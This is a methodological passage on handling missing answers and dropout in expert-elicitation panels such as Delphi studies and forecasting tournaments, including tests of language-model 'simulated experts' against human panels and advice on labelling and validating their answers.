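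Multiple imputation usually assumes that the recorded answers explain why others are missing. Seaman and Vansteelandt (2018) write in *Introduction to Double Robust Methods for Incomplete Data* that imputation typically uses data more efficiently than weighting, but it can involve extrapolation, which is hard to detect and can cause large bias. For example, if only security engineers answer a question on malware, a model trained on their answers can produce a plausible estimate of an economist's answer without any evidence that economists think like security engineers.

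A dozen experts provide too little data to build a model that predicts missing answers. In the 2020 Delphi study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, six people rated the importance of hybrid methods. To predict the six missing ratings, an analyst could look for another method whose ratings correlate with those of hybrid methods. But with six people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. There are 28 other methods to try, so one or two would probably pass by chance even if none were related, and the analyst would fill in half the ratings based on a chance correlation.

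A large panel can have the same problem on questions that few panellists answer. Only 34 of Saeri and colleagues' 272 panellists rated environmental harm. If the researchers had imputed the rest, seven-eighths of the ratings would have come from the model. Imputation is safest, but also changes the results least, in a large survey where few people skip a question.

Organisers should impute missing answers only for experts who probably have an opinion. An expert who has never heard of item response theory, for example, has no rating of it for a model to estimate. This is another reason to include a separate "don't know" box.

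### What missing ratings do to a ranking

Bounds can also show how much of a published ranking depends on the blanks. Hybrid methods topped the 2020 study's list with an average of 4.52 out of 5. If the six people who left them unrated had all given 1, the lowest rating, the full average would be:

(6 × 4.52 + 6 × 1) ÷ 12 = 2.76

If they had all given 5, it would be 4.76. For other items in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' tables, the same calculation gives these ranges.

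| Item | Published average | Raters out of 12 | Possible full average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid methods | 4.52 | 6 | 2.76 to 4.76 |
| Identifying clear forecasting targets | 4.29 | 7 | 2.92 to 4.59 |
| In-depth analysis of specific questions | 4.19 | 8 | 3.13 to 4.46 |
| Simulation and role-play games | 2.91 | 9 | 2.43 to 3.43 |
| Calibration training (lowest-rated method) | 2.79 | 7 | 2.04 to 3.71 |

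The ranges of all 29 methods overlap, so without some assumption about the missing ratings, nobody can be certain that the full panel would have ranked any method above another, even the top method above the bottom one.

Missing ratings affect the research questions less because more people rated them. Eleven of the 12 people rated the question of which forecasts matter for near-term decisions, giving it an average of 4.48. If all 12 had rated it, the average would be between 4.19 and 4.52. The two lowest-rated questions averaged 3.00 from eight people each, so with all 12 ratings they could reach 3.67 at most. The forecasts question would therefore rank above those two whatever the missing ratings were, at least among these 12 people.

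Six experts are unlikely to have all given hybrid methods the lowest possible rating, so the δ test is fairer. If the missing ratings would have differed from the recorded ones by an average of δ, the full average is 4.52 + 0.5δ. This equals the second-place method's average of 4.29 when δ is about −0.5. The six recorded ratings have a standard deviation of 0.83, so a half-point difference is plausible, and the evidence that hybrid methods rank first is weak. They would fall below the average for all methods, 3.64, only if the missing ratings averaged less than about 2.8. It would therefore have been reasonable to publish an unranked group of methods that the panel considered important.

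### Means and medians

Dropout often affects the median less than the mean. In the 20-person panel, the median stays at 10% whatever the people who left would now say, because more than half the panel (12 of 20) answered 10%. The mean could be anywhere from 14% to 34%.

That stability also means the median doesn't reflect how high the pessimists' estimates are. It would still be 10% if all eight pessimists had said 90%. If policymakers need to know whether a sizeable minority expects a catastrophe, the median is the wrong summary, even if dropout barely changes it.

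A median can also jump when a few people leave a nearly evenly divided panel. If 11 experts say 10% and nine say 40%, the median is 10%. If three of the 11 leave, the median becomes 40%, while the mean rises only from 23.5% to about 26%. When more than half of the answers are missing, the remaining answers put no limit on the full panel's median, because the missing answers could all be higher or all be lower.

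When experts forecast dates, a few answers far in the future can dominate the mean. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, and the mean year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2081, while the median was 2040. One person choosing 5000 instead of 2040 would raise the mean of 170 answers by 17 years. If that person had dropped out of the survey, the mean would have fallen by about as much.

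People could also tick "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. When asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%, 28 people (16.5%) ticked it. Leaving them out has the same effect as losing the panel's strongest sceptics. A median can include "never" if those answers are ranked after every year given, but a mean cannot. If the published median of 2075 covers only the people who gave a year, including the other 28 would move it to roughly the 60th percentile of the years given, which is probably later than 2075.

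### Scoring people who answered different questions

Forecasting tournaments have to compare people who skipped different questions. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 70% chance to an event that happened scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09.

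If each person's score is an average over the questions they answered, people can score well by choosing easy ones. In this example, forecaster A answers ten easy questions, and forecaster B answers the same ten plus ten hard ones.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole panel | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Forecaster A | 0.05 | skipped | 0.05 |
| Forecaster B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

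A appears to be far ahead, although B did better on the questions they both answered. One solution is to score people against the panel on each question. A beats the panel by 0.01 on average, and B by 0.04. Another solution is to give people the panel's score on every question they skip. A's average then becomes 0.175, and B wins with a lower average of 0.14.

Treating a skipped question as a forecast of 50% is a mistake because it would reward A for avoiding the hard questions. Forecasts of 50% always score 0.25, which is better than the panel's average of 0.30 on those questions.

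Relative scores can be unfair to specialists. If only virologists answer a question about viruses, each of them is scored against other virologists, while a generalist who answers an easy question is scored against everyone. Relative scores can also favour late forecasts, because a person who answers a week before the outcome has seen more news than someone who answered in the first month. Organisers should compare each forecast with those the panel had made by the same date.

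Someone who answers a single question and gets lucky could still have the best average relative score. Organisers can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of answers, or by scoring each skipped question as zero, which is the score for doing no better or worse than the panel. They need to announce the rule at the start because it affects which questions people answer.

### Replacement experts and panel size

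Health researchers who run Delphi studies lose people regularly. Among the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed in which the panel did not grow, the final round was 19% smaller than the first on average. Organisers can make up the numbers with new people, but that doesn't necessarily correct the result. Suppose they replace the four pessimists who left the 20-person panel with four experts who are typical of the original panel and average 22%. The new average is:

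(12 × 10 + 4 × 40 + 4 × 22) ÷ 20 = 18.4%

The replacements have brought the panel back to full size, but they have recovered only a fifth of the 4.5 points its average lost. To restore the average, the organisers would have to recruit people because they are pessimists. Recruiting people for their views is acceptable in a debate designed to have two equal sides, but in any other study it would let the organisers choose the result.

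Newcomers can also drop out. *Collaborative identification and prioritisation of mental health nursing care process metrics* describes a Delphi study that opened its third round to newcomers and had 233 participants in that round and 143 (61%) in the next. Newcomers should at least answer the first-round questions before they see any feedback, so that the organisers have an independent opinion from each of them.

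Inviting back people who missed a round is a better first step. In a randomised trial, *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey*, Boel, Navarro-Compan and colleagues (2021) divided 376 patients and experts in a form of spinal arthritis into two groups. They invited one group to all three rounds, and the other only if they had answered the previous round. In the third round, 61% of the first group answered, compared with 46% of the second. The first group had started with the lower response rate (58% against 65%), so greater initial willingness to respond does not explain the difference.

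Both groups chose almost the same outcomes for future trials to measure, though the group that was always invited back chose one more. Boel and colleagues conclude that inviting everyone back gives a better picture of the original panel without changing the result. In this study, the people who missed rounds apparently thought much like the others. Inviting everyone back would matter more in a panel where the people who missed rounds had different views.

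The trial also provided a natural test of panel size, because 122 people in one group and 110 in the other answered the same first questionnaire before the invitation rules had any effect. The two groups' average scores were very similar. *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* (Manyara, Purvis and colleagues, 2024) examined smaller panels by repeatedly drawing random samples from three health surveys with 175, 333 and 553 participants and counting how many questions had the same median in the sample as in the full survey.

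Samples of 60 people matched 81% of the medians on average, although one of the surveys needed 80 people to reach 80%. Doubling the sample from 80 to 160 added only three percentage points. Within a single group, such as one profession, samples of 20 to 30 people matched 64% to 77% of the medians. Manyara and colleagues suggest this may be enough, but about a quarter to a third of the medians were different.

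These figures apply to the people who finish, so a panel that loses 19% of its members needs to start with 74 people to end with 60. The figures also show only whether a smaller sample agrees with a bigger one. If sceptics had refused to join the survey of 553, a random sample of 60 would reproduce that bias. AI panels of nine or 12 people are far below either threshold, so a different panel drawn from the same list could easily produce a different ranking.

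### When to correct, give a range or start again

Before the first round, organisers should write down the conclusion they expect to report, such as "the panel puts the risk below 25%", and the largest δ they consider plausible. They can revise that δ if follow-up calls provide better evidence, but they should explain why. The table then gives a workable rule.

| What the checks show | What to publish |
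|---|---|
| The conclusion holds anywhere within the bounds | The observed result and the bounds |
| It fails at the bounds but holds for every plausible δ | The corrected and observed results, with the tipping point |
| A plausible δ overturns it | A range, with no single headline figure |
| A plausible δ changes the order of a ranking | Unnumbered groups of items |
| A whole group has left, or the plausible range would support opposite decisions | No conclusion on that question until the organisers have asked it again |

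For the 20-person panel, the bounds of 14% and 34% do not settle the 25% claim, and the tipping point is a 15-point move by the leavers. If the organisers think the leavers could have moved by at most ten points, they can publish 22% as the corrected average, beside the 17.5% they observed. If they think a 20-point move is plausible, they should publish a range of 18% to 26%, which allows for a move in either direction.

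As a rough guide, organisers shouldn't weight a group with fewer than five people left, because one unusual answer could then change the result too much. The 20-person panel has four pessimists left, so it falls just short of this minimum. Its organisers could still use the leavers' own first-round answers, which give the same 22% without using four people's answers to represent eight.

Organisers can start again without repeating the whole study. They can send everyone on the original list, including those who declined or left, just the one or two most important questions, and promise that the form takes five minutes. If a major AI result has come out since the first round, they should ask everyone again, because combining some people's old answers with other people's new ones would bring back the problem of news between rounds.

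## Filling gaps with simulated experts

A simulated expert is a language model instructed to answer as a panel member would. It doesn't get tired or leave between rounds, so organisers could use simulated experts to replace a panel, fill in answers that people left blank, or cover questions they don't have the resources to ask people. SaferAI has done the third, using human estimates for one of its nine cyberattack models and simulated experts' estimates for the other eight.

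In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 repeat SaferAI's two-round ransomware elicitation in about 11 minutes for $11. Paying nine people for 25 hours each would cost $22,500 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. The quality of the simulated answers is harder to judge, because nobody knows the true values of most quantities these panels estimate.

### One procedure, step by step

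Lorenz and Fritz follow the steps of a human Delphi study, with a language model in every role.

1. The researchers write five personas, each with a role, a background and a way of reasoning. The cybersecurity panel has a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
2. Each persona receives the question and the same evidence, and gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons without seeing the other answers.
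3. A mediator, also a language model, summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. It leaves out who said what and recommends no value.
4. Each persona reads the summary, then revises or confirms its estimate.
5. The researchers combine the final estimates. They use the mean for most single numbers and the median where one extreme answer could dominate. In a study of sea-level rise, where each persona gave a range, they pooled the ranges with equal weight.

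All five personas run on the same model. They differ only in the description they receive and in random variation between runs.

### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on numbers they could check. They took three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents complete cybersecurity tasks, hid one published success rate at a time, and asked the personas to estimate it from the remaining results. The estimates of GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average success rate.

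Memory doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers asked for the success rates on one benchmark without showing any other results, the errors were about three to four times larger. The panels also depended on the evidence they received. On two benchmarks the correlation was negative when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, and above 0.9 when they revealed them. (A negative correlation is what one would expect from uninformed guesses near the average of the visible scores, because that average is lower whenever the hidden score is high.)

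The tests used a single round, so they could not measure whether feedback improves the estimates. The personas' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so the ranges are not reliable margins of error.

Estimating one agent's score from a table of similar scores is also easier than estimating how many criminal groups would use a future AI model. Estimates of the second kind can only be checked against what human experts said.

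### Comparisons with human experts

In the malware workshop described earlier, GPT-5.1's average estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. A second human panel differed from the first by 16.6 points. Both models were closer to the first panel than the second panel was. This is an easy standard to meet, because panels this small can differ a lot by chance.

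The ransomware study is more revealing because its nine experts estimated quantities with no upper limit as well as probabilities. The models' probabilities were close to the experts', but their counts often were not. The table gives the median final estimates for an AI model that can solve the hardest benchmark task.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
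| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

SaferAI separately compared the same nine experts with five simulated personas on another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%.

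These differences multiply when SaferAI calculates total risk. If simulated experts gave the same chance of success as human experts but half the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack, the total would be an eighth as large. In SaferAI's results, the increase in risk from AI could be more than ten times as large with human estimates as with simulated ones. SaferAI's researchers warn that the simulated totals may be systematically too low. Eight of their nine models have no human estimates of AI's effect to compare with, though one cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated values for implausible ones.

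Opus 4.1 gave much higher counts than the human experts, while Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower quantities. Organisers therefore can't correct simulated answers by a fixed amount, and a successful test of one model does not validate the next version. (Fritz is a co-author of both papers, so the two comparisons are less independent than they look.)

Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat a 2019 elicitation on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. They write that the panels track the human medians in the near term. But for 2050 under high warming, both models gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120.

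### How feedback removed the right answer

One item in the ransomware study shows how a simulated panel can go wrong. The worksheet said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who pay hand over $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about the amount paid, and the human experts read it that way. But its wording could also mean the average over all successful attacks, including those where nobody pays:

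0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000

On each model, four of the five personas started from this lower figure. The fifth Opus 4.1 persona used the intended reading and estimated $575,000. The mediator then reported an average of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher. In the second round, that persona cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side". The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its estimate and pointed out that others were probably mixing in the payment rate.

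Veugelers and colleagues warned that tired human panellists may also move towards the average, but the personas did so without any fatigue. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. Every persona's first estimate for the least capable AI model was then within 6% of $550,000. Organisers of a human panel could rarely repeat a question like this.

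### Studies with other yardsticks

Simulated studies often have no human panel to compare with. In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) list the absence of dropout and fatigue among their method's advantages. They ran 12 simulated Delphi studies of five rounds each, with 5 or 15 experts, all on the same small OpenAI model. They judged the results by whether the same themes recurred. Geopolitics and international collaboration appeared in all 12 studies, and sustainability in three.

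Repetition shows that a result is stable, not that it is correct. The model's information was also about 15 months out of date, a serious limitation in a study of AI's future. And because simulated experts don't tire, Bertolotti and Mari built each new round from the average answers instead of focusing on the most disputed ones, which removed a main reason for having more than one round.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) simulated a cross-impact workshop on Germany's energy transition. One Google model played all five experts, who agreed on 15 factors with three states each. By the formula given earlier, that requires 1,890 judgments, or more than 31 hours at a minute each. A human workshop would almost certainly have had to cut the list.

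Ross and Ross judged their results by internal consistency and robustness. A computer program generated 10,000 pathways to 2050 from the panel's judgments, adding random shocks to the table of influences and to the scores calculated from it. This can show whether a scenario survives small errors in the table, but not whether the model was wrong about how, say, public acceptance affects the building of power lines, because every pathway starts from the same judgments. Ross and Ross kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words so that a human expert could check any of the judgments.

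Ten simulated stakeholders then chose one pathway, which reaches net-zero emissions. They had been instructed to prefer such pathways, so their choice is not evidence that real stakeholders would agree.

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, asked both simulated participants and 84 people, half of them experts, to trace the consequences of AI products such as a talking toy and a chatbot that imitates a dead relative. Other experts rated the resulting risks without knowing where each one came from. A group of 170 rated the simulated participants' risks, and another 120 rated the human participants' risks.

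The experts judged 93% of the simulated participants' risks to be systemic, meaning that they could affect society widely. For most products, well under half of the risks people listed without AI met this standard. However, the simulated participants had explicit instructions to produce systemic consequences, and different people rated the two sets of risks. Seven senior specialists who saw both sets were stricter, accepting about 75% of the simulated participants' risks. They also added 19 risks that the simulated participants had missed, such as that a child might tell the toy about abuse and no adult would hear of it.

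### How well models forecast

Forecasting contests provide better evidence of accuracy, because their questions eventually have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

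ForecastBench is the institute's continuously updated test. Its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so comparing them with newer models relies on a statistical extrapolation that the institute says is becoming less reliable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving models with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

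Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a more recent contest in which people and models forecast in the same season. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by about 20 points a year earlier. The four best individual forecasters in the 2026 contest were still human.

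The best models now forecast about as well as teams of skilled people, at least on questions that can be settled fairly soon, so it is reasonable to use a model as a forecaster. These results are weaker evidence that a model can estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, or how many criminals would use an AI model that does not exist yet.

### Five personas are not five experts

Personas run on the same model share its training and therefore many of its errors. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points when the same persona ran on different models. After feedback, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points and the gap between models only to 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five copies of a general "superforecaster" persona changed the average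 estimates by 3 points or less.

If the errors of *k* estimates have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the panel is worth this many independent estimates:

effective number = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

If the correlation between personas' errors is 0.8, to take an illustrative value, five personas give about as much information as 1.2 independent estimates, and a hundred give about as much as 1.25. Adding personas therefore makes the average more stable but hardly more accurate. Human experts also share errors, since they read the same papers, but they have different careers and sources.

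Using models from several companies helps, as the 4.4-point gap suggests, but probably less than it seems. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), models from four companies forecast all 104 matches. They agreed on the most likely result for 92% of matches, yet none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Independent experts would also agree on many favourites, so the 92% does not prove that the models copied a common source. But four matching answers from these models are weaker evidence than they would be from four people who had studied the teams separately.

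A larger panel can perform worse than a smaller one. In the contest Wilson describes, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, while a team of the ten best bots trailed by 0.26.

### Repeating published opinion

A model asked for the probability of human extinction from AI may reproduce the 5% median from the AI Impacts surveys, which many articles have quoted. If it does, organisers who report that simulated experts agree with the human survey are counting the survey twice.

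Forecasting tests have a version of this problem. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current prediction market price for some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten that price. The superforecaster median was among them, so failing to beat the price does not show that a forecaster is merely copying it. But a good score on these questions may come largely from the market price.

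Defenders can reply that human experts also repeat what they have read, and that a model can be given new evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent ice-sheet measurements to their sea-level study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%, but nobody can yet say whether they became more accurate. Many organisers also invite experts for knowledge they have not published, such as an engineer's experience with unreleased systems, which a model lacks unless someone supplies it.

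### What a filled blank hides

When organisers fill a gap with a simulated answer, readers can't see that a person did not answer. In the 2020 Delphi study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, only six of 12 experts rated hybrid forecasting methods, and the average rating had a standard error of 0.34. Adding six simulated ratings with the same spread would reduce the calculated standard error to 0.24, even though no more experts had answered.

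Blank answers are also informative. Only two people in that study rated item response theory, probably because the others did not know the term. A language model would readily have filled in the missing ratings, and the organisers would not have learned that their question was unclear. Similarly, the nine ransomware experts left 13% of the spaces for written reasons empty, which shows readers how fully the experts explained their numbers.

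Simulated answers may be least suitable for replacing people who left because they disagreed. SaferAI found that its simulated experts varied less than its human ones. If a model gave typical answers in place of the four pessimists who left the 20-person panel, those answers would correct the average no better than the typical replacement experts described earlier.

Clearly labeling simulated answers shows readers where experts' answers are missing, but it doesn't solve this problem. Statistical imputation can have the same problem, though its assumptions are usually easier to inspect than a language model's.

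### Helping people answer

Organisers can get much of the benefit by using models to reduce the work and leaving the judgments to people. Several of the seven specialists in the study by Fröhling and colleagues said that a ready-made list of risks saved them from starting with a blank page. Experts working without AI produced 7 to 17 risks per product, while those who could ask a model for suggestions produced 23 to 32. But the risks were no broader, as many were still not systemic. Organisers can avoid steering people by asking for their own ideas before showing them the model's.

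Organisers can also use models to test a questionnaire before any expert sees it. In the ransom example, the reasoning from all five GPT-5.1 personas mentioned the worksheet's inconsistency. If the organisers had run a simulated panel first, they could have fixed the wording before nine experts spent weeks on the study. This is probably the safest use of simulated experts, because the organisers can discard every number and keep only the list of unclear questions.

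During the study, a model could ask experts a short follow-up question when they leave an item blank or give an unclear reason. It could also flag contradictions, such as the estimate in SaferAI's study that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI. The expert should decide whether to change the answer, since an odd number may be deliberate.

In a large Delphi study, AI saves the most time when it summarises experts' reasons, which is how Saeri and colleagues used it. As the ransom example shows, a summary that presents someone as an outlier may push them towards the average, so it should give the reason for the unusual answer at least as much space as the number. Experts could check the summary of their own argument before the others see it.

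### When experts let a model answer

The reverse problem arises when a human expert pastes the questionnaire into a chatbot and submits its answers. Long forms that require written reasons make this tempting. The organisers would count each response as a separate human judgement, but several might in effect be the same answer. The panel would appear to have no dropout and surprisingly strong agreement.

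Writing style is a poor guide to which experts used AI to answer. In the ransomware study, the human experts' reasons averaged 234 characters, compared with 414 for Opus 4.1 and 736 for GPT-5.1, but a careful person may write at length and a model will write briefly on request. It is better to ask, and each round can include a question on whether the expert used AI for searching, for wording or for the estimate itself, with a promise that no answer will lead to exclusion. Organisers can also ask for the estimate before the reasons, and discuss a few answers by phone.

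A ban would be hard to enforce and would rule out harmless uses, such as help with English. Shortening the questionnaire removes much of the temptation.

### Labelling and testing simulated answers

Organisers should report human and simulated answers in separate columns and count only the people as experts. If nine people and five personas answered, the panel has nine members. The report should first give the main result without the simulated answers. It should also name the model and version, the date, the number of runs and the evidence supplied, and publish the prompts. Organisers should visibly mark each filled blank in both the data and the text.

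The label "GPT-5.1, average of five runs with different instructions" is more accurate than "Five cybersecurity experts (simulated)", which suggests a range of experience that the personas do not have.

Before using simulated answers to fill gaps, organisers can test them on answers they already have:

1. Hide a random fifth of the human answers and have the model predict them from the rest.
2. Compare its errors with those of a simple rule, such as using the average of the other experts' answers to that question.
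3. Calculate the errors separately for people with high and low estimates.
4. Repeat the test for people who later left, hiding some of their first-round answers.

The third step detects errors that cancel out in an overall average. In the 20-person panel, a model that predicted 22% for everyone would have an average error of zero, even though its predictions would be 12 points too high for each of the 12 optimists and 18 points too low for each of the eight pessimists.

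The fourth step matters because answers from people who stayed may not predict the answers of people who dropped out. This test can't show how the dropouts' views have changed since the first round, and it can't be run for people who never answered. For that group, short phone calls to a small random sample give better evidence than any number of simulated replies.
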